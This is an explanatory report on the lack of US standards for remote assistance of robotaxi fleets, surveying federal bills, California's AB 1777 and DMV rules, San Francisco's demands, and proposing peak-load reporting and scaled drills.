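No federal standard in the United States governed remote assistance in March 2026, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Without that number, a regulator can't calculate how many assistants a fleet needs.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced a bill that would set standards for where assistants work, their qualifications, connection delay and what companies must report. In July 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes or causing backups at intersections (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Neither set of standards was in force.

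California has gone further on emergencies. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, requires companies from July 2026 to keep a phone line for emergency officials and to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official's order. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) also mentions fines from 2028 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles. The state already regulates the training of remote staff. In December 2025 the DMV said it was drafting rules to make remote drivers safe, accountable and responsive, though assistants who only give advice may not count as drivers.

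San Francisco's mayor considered the state's rules inadequate. After the July stoppage, he asked for proof that companies can handle large incidents and for a manual override that works, since emergency crews had reported problems with the existing one. Cummings and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, want to require companies to get additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

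As officials and reporters describe them, none of these rules and proposals sets a minimum number of assistants or a maximum time for answering a car. A limit on connection delay would not ensure enough assistants or a prompt answer. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad, but a request can still wait ten minutes after it arrives for a person to read it.

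A more useful rule would require companies to report what share of requests staff answered before their deadline in the busiest ten minutes of the year, and what the cars did when nobody answered in time. Regulators could also require a drill before a company expands its fleet. The company would replay the requests of 20 December, scaled up to the new number of cars, to the staff who would be on duty.
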